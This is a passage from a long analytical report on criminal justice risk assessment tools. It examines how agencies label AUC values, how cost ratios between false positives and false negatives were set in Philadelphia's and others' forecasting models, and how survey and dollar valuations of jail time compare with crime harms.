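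Neither Fazel and colleagues nor Desmarais and Singh looked for cost ratios. Both teams recorded who was in each study, how the researchers ran it, how well the tool predicted and how consistently staff scored it. Either review could have included a report that stated a cost ratio without recording the ratio. The reviews therefore confirm Russell's description of what validation studies measure, but they don't show whether any agency behind those studies had set a cost ratio.

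Fazel and colleagues recognise that someone has to choose a cut-off. They write that false positives can mean prison instead of a community sentence, and that the danger of releasing someone who reoffends has to be weighed too. They recommend plotting sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off so that professionals can use the one they consider relevant. Such a plot would help an agency that knew both its cost ratio and the base rate.

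### When an AUC counts as good

Reviewers and agencies often label AUC values with words such as "good", but they do not agree on which label fits which value. Desmarais and Singh call an AUC poor below 0.55, fair from 0.55 to 0.63, good from 0.64 to 0.71 and excellent from 0.71 up. (The value 0.71 falls in both the top two bands.) The 2025 validation of the PSA in New Mexico used nearly the same boundaries but placed each label one step lower.

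| Result | AUC | Label on the New Mexico scale | Label on Desmarais and Singh's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA violence flag, New Mexico | 0.58 | Poor | Fair |
| PSA, new arrests, New Mexico | 0.68 | Fair | Good |
| PATTERN, men's general scale | 0.775 | Good | Excellent |

A county could thus describe the same tool as fair or good from the same numbers. Labels also differ between other documents. The consultants who revalidated Minnesota's prison tool called anything from 0.71 up "strong", while Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, called 0.71 "good". The Council of State Governments Justice Center, a non-profit organisation that advises states, turned Desmarais and Singh's review into a guide for agencies, *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*. The guide explains its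 top label with the sentence "Tools coded as excellent demonstrated excellent predictive validity."

The difference can change how a widely used tool is rated. Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 in independent studies of the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a 54-item questionnaire that many probation and prison agencies use. Those results are fair to good on Desmarais and Singh's scale, but Fazel and colleagues describe the evidence for sentencing tools as typically poor to moderate. They chose not to label individual AUCs because published benchmarks are inconsistent and the right one depends on how an agency uses the tool.

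Desmarais and Singh took their AUC boundaries from Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores of people who reoffend and people who do not both follow bell curves with the same spread, those values correspond to AUCs of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. An "excellent" tool therefore separates the two groups by an amount that psychologists consider large.

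That amount may still be too small for the decision at hand. If such a tool, with a d of 0.8, has a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the people who do not have the outcome, it will flag about 32% of those who do. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, it flags about 16 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so about six out of seven flags are false positives. At a base rate of 27.5%, as in the invented county, slightly more than half of its flags are correct, yet the tool is labeled "excellent" at both base rates.

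A tool's label can also depend on the measure used. Desmarais and Singh's summary rates COMPAS good by its AUC, fair by its correlation and poor by its odds ratio. They observe that COMPAS looks good mainly because more studies used the AUC.

One likely reason is that an odds ratio depends on the size of the step being compared. On PATTERN's general scale for men, each extra point raises the odds of reoffending by about 5%, an odds ratio of 1.05, which is poor on Desmarais and Singh's scale. For the same tool and the same men, the odds ratio is about 1.6 (fair) over ten points and about 3.4 (good) over 25 points.

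The choice of outcome can also change how tools rank. In Desmarais and Singh's review, a Wisconsin tool was best at predicting violations of supervision rules, while several others, including the federal PCRA, were better at predicting new offences. Desmarais and Singh sensibly advise agencies to decide which outcome they care about more before choosing a tool. That decision is the same sort of judgement as setting a cost ratio.

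### What agencies and researchers are told to report

The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a branch of the US Justice Department that funds state and local agencies, supported a brief on this subject in 2017. The brief, Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Validation of Risk Assessment Tools*, was written by KiDeuk Kim and carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the department's official position. It suggests questions that agencies should ask about any tool:

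- How well does it separate people who have the outcome from people who do not?
- How closely do its predictions match the observed rates?
- How often does it wrongly rate a low-risk person as high risk, and the reverse?
- How much do the results change with the sample, the method, or the race, ethnicity and gender of the people assessed?

An agency that followed this advice would know its tool's AUC, calibration and error rates, which is more than most of the studies in the reviews report. The brief does not explain how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

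Its definition of a false positive could also mislead, because even a tool that estimates everyone's risk exactly, like the one in the invented county, flags many people whom the police never arrest. An official might mistake them for low-risk people whom the tool had misjudged and ask for a better tool, but the only way to reduce their number is to flag fewer people.

The brief explains when a tool performs "well enough" with the example of a buyer who has a rule for choosing corn seeds. Half of the chosen seeds grow, which the brief calls quite high if only 10% of all seeds would grow. Comparing the rule with this base rate is useful, but it leaves out what the buyer loses by each mistake. If planting a dud wastes scarce land, a 50% success rate may be too low. A buyer who has land to spare and hates to lose a healthy plant might ignore the rule and plant every seed.

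The Council of State Governments Justice Center's guide for agencies focuses mainly on which outcome an agency wants to predict, which people it will assess, and what information and time its staff will have. It also recommends that decision-makers work with researchers to ensure the scoring threshold suits the intended population. An agency could follow this advice by checking failure rates on each side of the threshold without discussing how bad each type of error is.

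Fazel and colleagues point researchers to stricter reporting guidelines, written for prediction models in medicine, which recommend giving true and false positives and negatives along with the AUC. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018), which sets out ten questions for anyone choosing a violence risk tool, had already recommended guidelines of this type for such tools.

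Beaudry and colleagues' English study of OxRec, a tool for predicting violent reoffending after release from prison, comes close to meeting these guidelines. The team tested both calibration and discrimination, and set its cut-offs before looking at the results. One cut-off was a 40% risk of violent reoffending within two years. If the scores are well calibrated, that cut-off implies that missing a violent reoffender is 1.5 times as bad as flagging someone needlessly. Readers can work out this ratio because the cut-off is a probability rather than a number of points. Whether an English prison or probation service would accept the ratio would depend on what it does to the people it flags.

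### What the law requires

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) reports that in 2017, 14 states enacted laws that established or regulated pretrial assessments, or passed bills directing the development of a local tool. By 2019, close to two-thirds of the jurisdictions in a national survey used a pretrial assessment tool.

The First Step Act requires the attorney general to validate PATTERN statistically every year and to check whether prisoners at the same risk level reoffend at different rates in different demographic groups. It doesn't require a statement of how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or the error rates that show how PATTERN weighs the two. The outside consultants reported those rates because they decided that the AUC was not enough, and a future reviewer could drop them.

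California's SB 36 is similar. A county can meet the law's accuracy requirement with an AUC, and because scales label the same AUC differently, the county has some freedom in describing the result. The law's definition of validation does not include a cost ratio. The requirement to look for disparate effects may lead a county to compare false positive rates between groups, as ProPublica did in Florida, but it can do so without deciding how bad a false positive is.

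Virginia's legislature did give its sentencing commission a number, but the 25% diversion target is a share of people, not a cost ratio.

American law explicitly weighs the two kinds of error in the standards of proof judges must apply, but not in the rules for validating tools. Judges have put the federal bail statute's standard for finding a defendant dangerous at about 75% certainty, which implies that a needless detention is about three times as bad as a wrongful release.

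The federal pretrial tool operates under the same statute. Among released defendants in its highest risk category, fewer than 4% were arrested for violence. The two figures measure different things, because a judge hears evidence about a particular defendant, and "dangerous" need not mean "likely to be arrested for violence before trial". But a judge deciding how much a score should count toward a finding of danger needs some way to relate them, and a validation that reports only an AUC does not provide one.

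## Agencies that put a number on the trade-off

In 2005 the leaders of Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to help them find the people most likely to commit violence. The department, part of the city's court system, supervised about 50,000 people. Officers in its neighbourhood units typically supervised 150 to 200 people each, and most of those people saw their officer for 10 to 15 minutes a month, whatever their record. The partnership produced a series of forecasts, and for two of them the researchers received a cost ratio from department officials before building each model.

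### A forecast of homicide

Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, tried to predict which people starting supervision would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. About 1 in 100 were. The researchers asked officials how much worse it was to miss one of these people than to flag someone wrongly. The officials considered a miss very serious. They worried much less about a false positive, because the main loss would be money spent on extra services, which the person might need anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a miss was 10 times as bad.

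That number had to go into the model itself, a random forest made up of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases by a series of questions, such as whether the person was under 23, into small groups of people with similar outcomes. A new person is sorted by the same questions and receives the most common outcome in the group they land in. Each tree is built from a different random sample of past cases, with only a few randomly chosen predictors available at each question. The forecast is the outcome predicted by the largest number of trees.

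Homicide charges are so rare that an unweighted forest would forecast almost none, because hardly any group would contain a majority of people who were later charged. The researchers therefore changed the mix of people in each tree's sample. In their 30,000 training cases, 322 people faced a charge, or about 11 for every 1,000 who did not. To count each of the 322 ten times as heavily, an analyst would draw about 108 of them for every 1,000 others. In that sample, a group with a true risk of 9.1%, the cut-off for a cost ratio of 10, would contain equal numbers of people who did and did not face a charge, and the trees would tend to flag anyone riskier.

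Instead of relying on this arithmetic, Berk and colleagues adjusted the samples by trial and error until the forest made about ten false positives for each false negative. In the training cases, it made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives. In 33,190 cases held back for testing, it made 2,193 false positives and 198 false negatives, and correctly flagged 147 people. Berk and colleagues had used the officials' cost ratio as a target for error counts, as in the forecast of missed court dates described earlier.

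At a cost ratio of 10, the flags in the test cases caused 2,193 units of harm and avoided only 1,470, so the department would have done better to flag nobody. The flags are worthwhile only if missing someone who should have been flagged is at least 15 times as bad as supervising someone too closely. Officials might well have accepted a ratio of 15, since they thought a false positive did little harm, but nobody asked them about it. The researchers also tried ratios from 7 to 12, and the results did not change enough to cause concern.

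For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the training cases. It flagged two people out of 30,000 and was right about one. The researchers attribute the forest's advantage to its handling of complicated relationships, such as the steep fall in risk between ages 18 and 30. However, they describe a weight on errors only for the forest, so the weight probably explains some of the advantage.

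Accounts differ on whether the department used this model. According to the 2009 paper, the model produced forecasts for new cases at intake, and a new special unit took on the people the model identified. Each officer had fewer than 20 of them, and the unit offered therapy and help with health, literacy and work. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) states that the department never used the murder forecasts for live predictions about people entering supervision. Geoffrey Barnes is an author of both.

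Berk (2009), in *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime*, used a higher ratio, treating one false negative as about as bad as 20 false positives. He was forecasting who would commit or attempt homicide or be a victim of either. Some of his false negatives were therefore victims the supervising agency had failed to protect, which is a different harm from failing to stop a killer. Barnes and Hyatt also mention an earlier Philadelphia model that picked out people unlikely to commit a serious crime, but they give no ratio for it.

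### From 10 to 2.6

The department then wanted a forecast for everyone who started supervision, and its leaders thought murder was too narrow an outcome. A model that forecast only murder put future rapists and armed robbers in the lower-risk group. The new tool had three levels. High risk meant a forecast of at least one serious offence (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years. Moderate risk meant a forecast of lesser offences only, and low risk meant a forecast of none. The researchers counted only offences charged in Philadelphia.

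After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, the department's leaders decided that it could treat at most about 15% of its cases as high risk, with 25% to 30% as moderate risk and the rest as low risk.

They also chose a cost ratio, and again their first choice was 10. Barnes and Hyatt report that the resulting model classified far more people as high risk than the department could manage. They do not give the number, but if the model made ten false positives for each false negative and found 80% of the cases that led to a serious offence, it would have flagged roughly 27% of all cases. If it found fewer of those cases at the same ratio, it would have flagged even more cases overall.

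The researchers built at least 30 forests before they had three that the department put into live use, known as Models A, B and C. For Model C, which went live in November 2011, they published these results:

| | New serious offence within two years | No new serious offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 | 18,812 |
| Not flagged | 4,468 | 96,655 | 101,123 |
| Total | 11,580 | 108,355 | 119,935 |

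Of all cases, 9.7% led to a serious offence, and the model flagged 15.7%. It flagged 61% of the cases that led to a serious offence (sensitivity) and 11% of those that did not (the false positive rate). Among flagged cases, 38% led to a serious offence (positive predictive value), compared with 4.4% of the others, so flagged cases were about 8.6 times as likely to do so. Barnes and Hyatt write that they were more than 13 times as likely, but 13 is the odds ratio.

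Dividing the 11,700 false positives by the 4,468 false negatives gives 2.6. Barnes and Hyatt call this the final cost ratio and write that the department's leaders determined it. The National Institute of Justice's article on the project, *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), presents 2.6 as the ratio the department chose.

### What the 2.6 measures

The figure of 2.6 is a ratio of error counts. The same forecasts would produce it whatever the leaders thought about the harm of each error. The researchers set the relative weight of the errors when they built each tree's sample, and the report does not give that weight.

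The caseload limit did much to determine the result. The number of flagged cases is the sum of true positives and false positives, and the number of cases with a serious offence is the sum of true positives and false negatives. Subtracting one from the other removes the true positives:

False positives − false negatives = cases flagged − cases with the outcome

For Model C, this is 18,812 − 11,580, or 7,232. The caseload limit largely set the first number, and the definition of a serious offence set the second. With both set, the ratio of false positives to false negatives depended only on how well the model predicted. If it had flagged the same number of cases, it would have made 4.1 false positives for each false negative by finding 80% of those with a serious offence, and 2.0 by finding 35%. The ratio could therefore have varied this much even if the leaders' values had stayed the same.

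Capacity also influenced what counted as a serious offence. Barnes and Hyatt explain that following people for five years instead of two would have pushed the share with a serious offence above 15%. Under the caseload limit, false negatives would then have outnumbered false positives, which the department considered unacceptable. Counting burglary and simple assault as serious offences would have created the same problem.

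There is a good defence of working this way. If a department can closely supervise only 15% of its cases, it should choose the riskiest 15%. For that it needs a tool that ranks people well, not a cost ratio, so the AUC would be a reasonable measure here. The cost ratio matters for deciding whether 15% is enough. Leaders who believed that a miss was ten times as bad as a needless flag had an argument for asking the city for more officers, but readers could no longer see that argument once the published ratio became 2.6.

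By these counts, flagging the high-risk cases was worthwhile if a miss was at least 1.6 times as bad as a needless flag. Extending close supervision to the moderate level would have been worthwhile only if a miss was more than about 17 times as bad. Leaders could therefore have supported the same use of the three levels with either a ratio of 2.6 or the original 10.

A tool with three levels also has more than one ratio. The researchers calculated 2.6 for the high-risk level, 1.2 for the moderate level and 0.5 for the low-risk level. The low-risk ratio is low because leaders wanted to be confident that people rated low risk would stay out of trouble, and 81% of those cases had no new charge within two years. In the two most extreme kinds of error, the model rated 7,147 cases with no new offence as high risk and 2,220 cases with a serious offence as low risk, a ratio of 3.2.

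In both Philadelphia projects, officials treated a false positive mostly as a cost to the department. Barnes and Hyatt describe such errors as an unwarranted use of its resources, and the officials who were asked about homicide thought mainly of the price of services. But a false positive also affects the person flagged. According to the National Institute of Justice, everyone classified as high risk had the same reporting requirements, rules and likelihood of sanctions for breaking them. In the trial described at the start, intensive supervision did not reduce offending and sent more people to jail. If Philadelphia's protocol had similar effects, a cost ratio that counted the harm to people flagged would have been lower than the one its leaders gave.

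### Weaker results on older cases

Model C's results come from the same cases the researchers used to build it, but each tree was tested on cases left out of its own sample, which usually gives a fair estimate. For a stricter test, the researchers ran all three live models on 15,088 cases from 2001 that none of them had used.

| On the 2001 cases | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of live use | March 2009 to April 2010 | April 2010 to November 2011 | From November 2011 |
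| Flagged as high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| False positives per false negative | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Model C's sensitivity fell from 61% to 35%, and its positive predictive value from 38% to 21%. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that small differences between the two groups of cases may explain the drop in overall accuracy. The base rates were similar, at 9.7% and 8.9%, so these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. More than a third of the people in the original data had several cases, so a tree could be trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another, and a single later offence could count in both. That would inflate the first set of results.

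In the 2001 cases, flagging people as high risk was worthwhile only if a miss was at least 3.8 times as bad as a needless flag. If the department's ratio really had been 2.6, it would have done less harm by flagging nobody. At its original ratio of 10, it should also have flagged people at moderate risk, because flagging them becomes worthwhile at about 8.1.

The department deliberately allowed more high-risk flags with each version. Its managers had learned that many new flags fell on people already under high-risk supervision and that slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail or prison on any given day, so officers had room for more cases. Moving from Model A to Model C added roughly 370 false positives among the 2001 cases and removed about 70 false negatives, which makes sense only if a false negative is more than five times as bad as a false positive. This ratio is approximate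 because the models also differed in other ways. But Barnes and Hyatt attribute the change to workload and don't mention any new view of how bad a false negative is.

They offer one argument that the false positives were less wrong than they seem. Of the 2001 cases flagged by Model C, 21% led to a serious offence within two years, 36% within five and nearly 45% within eight, so some of the errors correctly predicted a serious offence that happened too late to count. But predicting these later offences is of little use to a department that supervises someone for two years, and more than half of the flagged cases had still not led to a serious offence after eight years.

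By February 2013 the tool had been in use for four years and had handled more than 120,000 new cases, according to the National Institute of Justice. Its later history is less clear. In a 2019 paper on arraignments, Richard Berk, who supplied the statistical models for Philadelphia, and Ayya Elzarka defended an existing probation tool against protesters. They wrote that it did not use zip codes, but did not name the place where it was used. If they meant Philadelphia, the department must have replaced Model C, which relied heavily on zip codes.

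### Washington, DC, and Pennsylvania's parole board

The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC. A 2016 conference abstract, *Predicting Risk for Violence, Weapons, or Sex Offense among Supervised Offenders*, describes the Triage Screener, a tool the agency was developing to predict an arrest for violence, a weapons offence or a sex offence within 180 days. The agency's existing tool could take up to 35 days to produce a result. The new one would give a score on the first day of supervision, without an interview.

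According to the abstract, the agency decided in advance what error rate was acceptable, given its duty to protect the public and its need for manageable caseloads. It then built the tool to weigh the two errors differently. The abstract does not give the ratio of the weights. It is also unclear whether the agency set the weights or only the acceptable error rate, which is a separate choice. The mention of caseloads suggests that capacity played a part, as it did in Philadelphia.

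The abstract reports an accuracy of over 70%. It seems very likely that fewer than 30% of people had one of these arrests within 180 days, and if so, a tool that flagged nobody would also be over 70% accurate.

Pennsylvania's state parole board began receiving forecasts in 2012. False negatives had prompted the project. In 2008 two people on parole shot and killed two police officers, and the governor ordered a review. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes how Berk and state officials then built a random forest that predicted a violent arrest, a non-violent arrest or no arrest. The board commented on early results, and the researchers revised the model several times. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016) gives a similar history. Neither account of the model's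 development includes a cost ratio, although Berk had argued in 2011 that parole forecasts need one.

A footnote in Berk's paper mentions equal weights for false positives and false negatives, but they apply to a separate model that predicted the board's own decisions. That model shows which facts the board relied on, so its errors harm nobody.

Berk argues that the forecasts were accurate enough to improve parole decisions. Of the people released after their first hearing, 58% were arrested within two years. He estimates that the share would have been 27% if the board had released only people the model predicted would not be arrested. This estimate covers false negatives but not false positives, the people the board would have kept in prison who would not have been arrested.

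The board did not follow the forecasts so strictly. It paroled 62% of people at their first hearing when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. After the board began receiving forecasts, the odds of a violent arrest among released people fell by about a third. Berk compared people released before and after a gradual change, so other events around that time could have contributed. If the forecasts did cause the improvement, the board may have achieved it mainly by changing whom it released, while refusing only a few more people.

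### Forecasts at arraignment

In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) used data from 300,000 arraignments in a large metropolitan area. At an arraignment, a defendant's first court appearance, a magistrate decides whether to release them. The study predicted whether a released defendant would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a non-violent crime or not arrested. Arraignment officials had provisionally chosen to weight all types of error equally, a ratio of 1 to 1, but had yet to decide which ratios to use in practice. Berk and Elzarka call the choice of ratios "a very important component of any classification enterprise", but leave it aside because their paper is about race.

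They again matched the ratio to error counts. For Black and white defendants combined, the model made 13,926 false positives and 11,395 false negatives when predicting violent arrests, or about 1.2 to 1. It was correct for 4,051 (23%) of the 17,977 people it flagged for violence. If a missed violent arrest and a needless detention were equally bad, a magistrate should flag only people whose risk is above 50%. Detaining everyone the model flagged would be justified only if missing a violent arrest was at least 3.4 times as bad as a needless detention.

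The 1 to 1 ratio also limited how many violent cases the model could identify. It flagged only 26% of the people who had a violent arrest. Berk and Elzarka note that giving violent cases more weight could have raised this share, but the officials' provisional ratio prevented it.

The forecast of missed court dates from the same line of work used a cost ratio of 0.5, treating a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative. Berk and colleagues built this into a regression model by weighting cases, but they describe the weights in two contradictory ways. In one passage, people who missed court count double, and in another, people who attended do. Only the second version matches the ratio of 0.5. The first would turn it into 2, so an agency that copied that passage would reverse its own policy. The published results have more than twice as many false negatives as false positives, which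 suggests that Berk and colleagues used the second version.

### Who chose the numbers

The table shows who chose each ratio and whether the forecast affected real cases. The fourth column gives the lowest cost ratio at which using the flag does less harm than flagging nobody.

| Forecast | Ratio given | Who chose it | Lowest ratio that justifies the flag | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide, Philadelphia | 10 | Department officials, when asked | 15 | Disputed |
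| Serious offence, Philadelphia | 10, later reported as 2.6 | Department leaders, within a caseload limit | 1.6, or 3.8 on the 2001 cases | Live from 2009 |
| Violence at arraignment | 1 | Arraignment officials, provisionally | 3.4 | Research |
| Missed court dates | 0.5 | Researchers, broadly in line with officials' wishes | 0.85 | Research |
| Violence, weapons or sex offence, Washington, DC | Not given | The supervision agency | Unknown | In development in 2016 |
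| Arrest on parole, Pennsylvania | Not given | Unknown | Unknown | Phased in from 2012 |

In most of the rows with figures, the flag is justified only at a ratio higher than the one officials gave. This follows from using the ratio as a target for error counts:

Lowest ratio that justifies the flag = error-count ratio × (1 − sensitivity) / sensitivity

If a model finds exactly half of the people with the outcome, the last part of the formula equals 1 and the two ratios agree. If it finds fewer than half, its flags are justified only at a higher cost ratio than the target. The homicide model found 43%, the arraignment model 26% and the missed-court model 32%. In the table, only Model C in its original data found more than half. Forecasts of rare crimes will usually miss most of the people who commit them, so if officials state a cost ratio and receive a model tuned to error counts, they will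 usually get more flags than their ratio supports.

Still, officials in Philadelphia discussed how bad each error was, settled on a number, and let researchers publish it, which the agencies behind the validation reports did not do. Two of the department's researchers co-wrote the homicide paper. The original ratio of 10 therefore counts as a stated weight. The 2.6 ratio is a weaker case because it came out of the modelling and the leaders accepted it. The 1 to 1 ratio at arraignment is weaker still because officials had said they would replace it.

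Richard Berk worked on every forecast in the table except possibly the one in Washington. He was not formally part of the grant that paid for Philadelphia's live tool, but Barnes and Hyatt call him the driving force behind it. His involvement probably explains most of these ratios, because he and his colleagues ask for a ratio before they start. They need one to set how their models treat rare outcomes. Someone who builds a points scale can finish it, publish an AUC and leave the cut-offs to others without ever considering a ratio.

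Berk's involvement did not guarantee a published ratio, as the parole board's forecasts show, and neither does the use of random forests. Barnes and Hyatt mention that Maryland also produced random forest forecasts for its own agencies, but give no ratio for them. Other agencies may have agreed on a ratio with a private vendor and never published it. Academic researchers have a reason to publish their methods, so their projects are easier to find.

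Washington's Triage Screener is the most interesting exception because it was built with logistic regression, like many risk tools. Applying a cost ratio to such a model only requires changing the cut-off. If the agency did set its costs first, as the abstract states, any agency with a conventional tool could do the same.

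## What weights people choose, and what changes when the weight is varied

Officials in Philadelphia named a cost ratio when researchers pressed them for one, but they spoke only for their own department. Other researchers have asked judges and the public similar questions, or have tried to derive an answer from the harm that jail and crime do to people. The answers differ widely, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

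### Asking the public and judges

In a survey experiment published in 2023, researchers asked 575 Americans to choose a cost ratio for a risk assessment tool. Each person read a short case description, in which the researchers randomly varied the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process. People preferred ratios with more false positives than false negatives, but they accepted fewer false positives than the ratios behind existing tools allow. The seriousness of the offence and people's skill with numbers both affected their choices. The researchers did not list the stage of the process among their main findings.

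These respondents would apparently want existing tools to flag fewer people. But "cost ratio" in this research seems to mean the number of false positives accepted for each false negative, as it does in Berk's work. If so, the respondents' answers may not show how bad they think each error is.

Research on criminal convictions is mixed on how people weigh the two errors. Xiong et al. (2017) note that earlier work assumed, without checking, that the public accepts Blackstone's principle, and they describe its acceptance as declining. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that many people consider crime control at least as important as avoiding wrongful convictions, and suggests that this helps explain divisions over bail reform. But Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) found the opposite tendency in three experiments with 2,492 people. They asked about "proxy crimes", acts that legislatures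 ban because they tend to accompany another crime, such as travel that may be linked to terrorism. Attitudes to these laws depended mainly on how many innocent people they would convict. Respondents may have found it easier to picture themselves as the innocent traveller than as the defendant in a trial.

In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), John Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges how likely violence would have to be before they ordered short-term civil commitment, which means holding someone in a psychiatric hospital as a danger to others. The judges chose among five risk classes from an earlier study of violence, and as a group they set the threshold at the third class, whose members had a 26% likelihood of committing a violent act. By the cut-off rule, ordering commitment at that risk makes sense only if a false negative is at least 2.8 times as bad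 as a false positive.

The 26 judges varied widely around the group figure. That figure is also far from the 75% that federal judges gave in 1982 for "clear and convincing evidence", a probability that implies a cost ratio of one third. Some of the gap may exist because the questions differed. One was about a hospital stay, which can include treatment, and the other was about how sure a judge must be of a fact. The rest could come from vague wording in the law. According to *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, commitment statutes and model rules use phrases such as "likely to cause harm to others" or "substantial risk", so two judges can apply the same words at very different levels of risk.

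### Comparing a day in jail with a crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson start from constitutional law instead of asking people for a ratio. The law allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the person's interest in liberty, but it does not explain how to compare the two. They read this standard as requiring that detention prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that the harm to the person in jail must count in full because the law forbids punishment before conviction.

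Stevenson and Mayson then needed to measure the harms of jail and crime on one scale. They asked people to imagine suffering each harm themselves, with questions such as how long a stay in jail would harm them as much as a burglary. Economists often ask instead how much people would pay to avoid a harm, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one to avoid the same experience. The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and an aggravated assault with a month. Answers were consistent across race, gender and class. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's, according to *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article by the same two scholars in The Appeal.

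By these answers, jailing someone for a month does as much harm as one serious assault, so it prevents as much harm as it does only if the person would otherwise certainly commit one. Jailing someone for 15 days does half as much harm, so the cut-off falls to a 50% risk. The table gives cut-offs for other periods, assuming that each day in jail is equally harmful. As before, it counts a false negative as the harm of the assault minus the harm of the detention that would have prevented it.

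| Time in jail | Risk of a serious assault in that time that justifies it | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.3% | 29 |
| 3 days | 10% | 9 |
| 15 days | 50% | 1 |
| 30 days | 100% | 0 |

The same values produce cost ratios from 29 to 0, depending only on how long the person stays in jail. A court that adopted a single ratio for "detention" without specifying how long it lasts would be using several different weights.

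No tool comes close to these cut-offs. Stevenson and Mayson cite the 2010 validation of COMPAS in Broward County, where people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of an arrest for violence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offence. If the risk is spread evenly over the month, detaining people for only a day or a week does not improve the ratio, because preventing one offence would still take 40 months of jail in total.

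That gap could be narrower for several reasons. Police do not make an arrest for every violent crime, and if only one in four led to an arrest, the gap would be tenfold. The 2.5% figure is for people whom judges released, and those they detained may have been more dangerous. Some defendants are most dangerous in the first days after an arrest, which would favour short stays, but the harm of jail may also be concentrated in those days. *Research roundup*, from the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, reviews studies of the first 72 hours in jail and concludes that no stay is short enough to be safe. The figures above are for burglary, robbery and non-sexual assault, so a court that feared a killing would need a separate estimate.

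The survey counts only harm to the people directly involved. Stevenson and Mayson expect both crime and incarceration to harm others too, since crime frightens a neighbourhood and incarceration can as well. That is reasonable as a first approximation, but they did not measure these wider harms.

Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts detain so many people because officials quietly discount the welfare of those accused. On the Broward figures, a court would have to count the suffering of a person in jail at no more than one fortieth of a victim's to justify jailing the whole top group. Stevenson and Mayson argue that the presumption of innocence rules out such discounting. They concede, though, that it can seem unjust to give equal weight to a defendant and someone the defendant has credibly threatened.

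Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed the same method and used it to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crime. They asked how long people would spend in prison to avoid being the victim of various crimes, and likewise found that some crimes routinely bring sentences far larger than that harm. *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article by the four scholars, reports one disagreement between their studies. Women in Bambauer and Roth's survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

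### What dollar estimates imply

Dollar estimates can support the opposite conclusion. Researchers asked households what they would pay each year for programmes that cut crime in their communities by 10%. The typical answer was $75 to $150, which the researchers converted into about $23,000 for each burglary prevented, $60,000 for each serious assault and $213,000 for each armed robbery.

Wheeler uses illustrative jail costs of $200 for booking and $50 a day, so a month in jail costs $1,700. Dividing this by the dollar cost assigned to each crime gives the risk above which a month in jail pays for itself.

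| Crime prevented | Cut-off from dollar values | Cut-off from the median survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 7.4% | Never justified |
| Serious assault | 2.8% | 100% |
| Armed robbery (robbery in the survey) | 0.8% | Never justified |

Broward's highest risk group, at 2.5% a month, is just below the cut-off for serious assault under the dollar figures, but below it by a factor of 40 under the survey answers. Most of the difference comes from how jail time is valued, since Wheeler's $50 a day covers the jail's expenses but not the detainee's suffering. If a serious assault does $60,000 of harm and a month in jail is equally bad, a day in jail does the detainee about $2,000 of harm.

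The two methods also disagree about which crimes are worse. Households valued preventing an armed robbery at 3.6 times as much as preventing a serious assault, while the median survey respondent considered a robbery only a tenth as bad as an assault. Part of the difference is that households were valuing armed robbery specifically. They were also valuing safety for their whole community, so their figures probably include fear among people who are never robbed. An official could defend either method, but combining the crime values from one with the jail costs from the other leaves out the detained person's suffering.

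### A trial in Dane County

A court also needs to know whether using a tool improves its decisions. According to *Man and machine*, a tool that predicts well may still not outperform judges, and one that does outperform them may still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. A randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides evidence on both points.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai, Greiner and colleagues, found that the PSA had little overall effect on a judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, a court employee numbered new cases in sequence, and the researchers used this numbering to decide, effectively at random, whether the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases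 the person without a deposit.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) counted errors in the trial using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases enrolled. They define a false negative as someone who received a signature bond and then missed court or had a new arrest. A false positive is someone who received cash bail but would have done neither on a signature bond.

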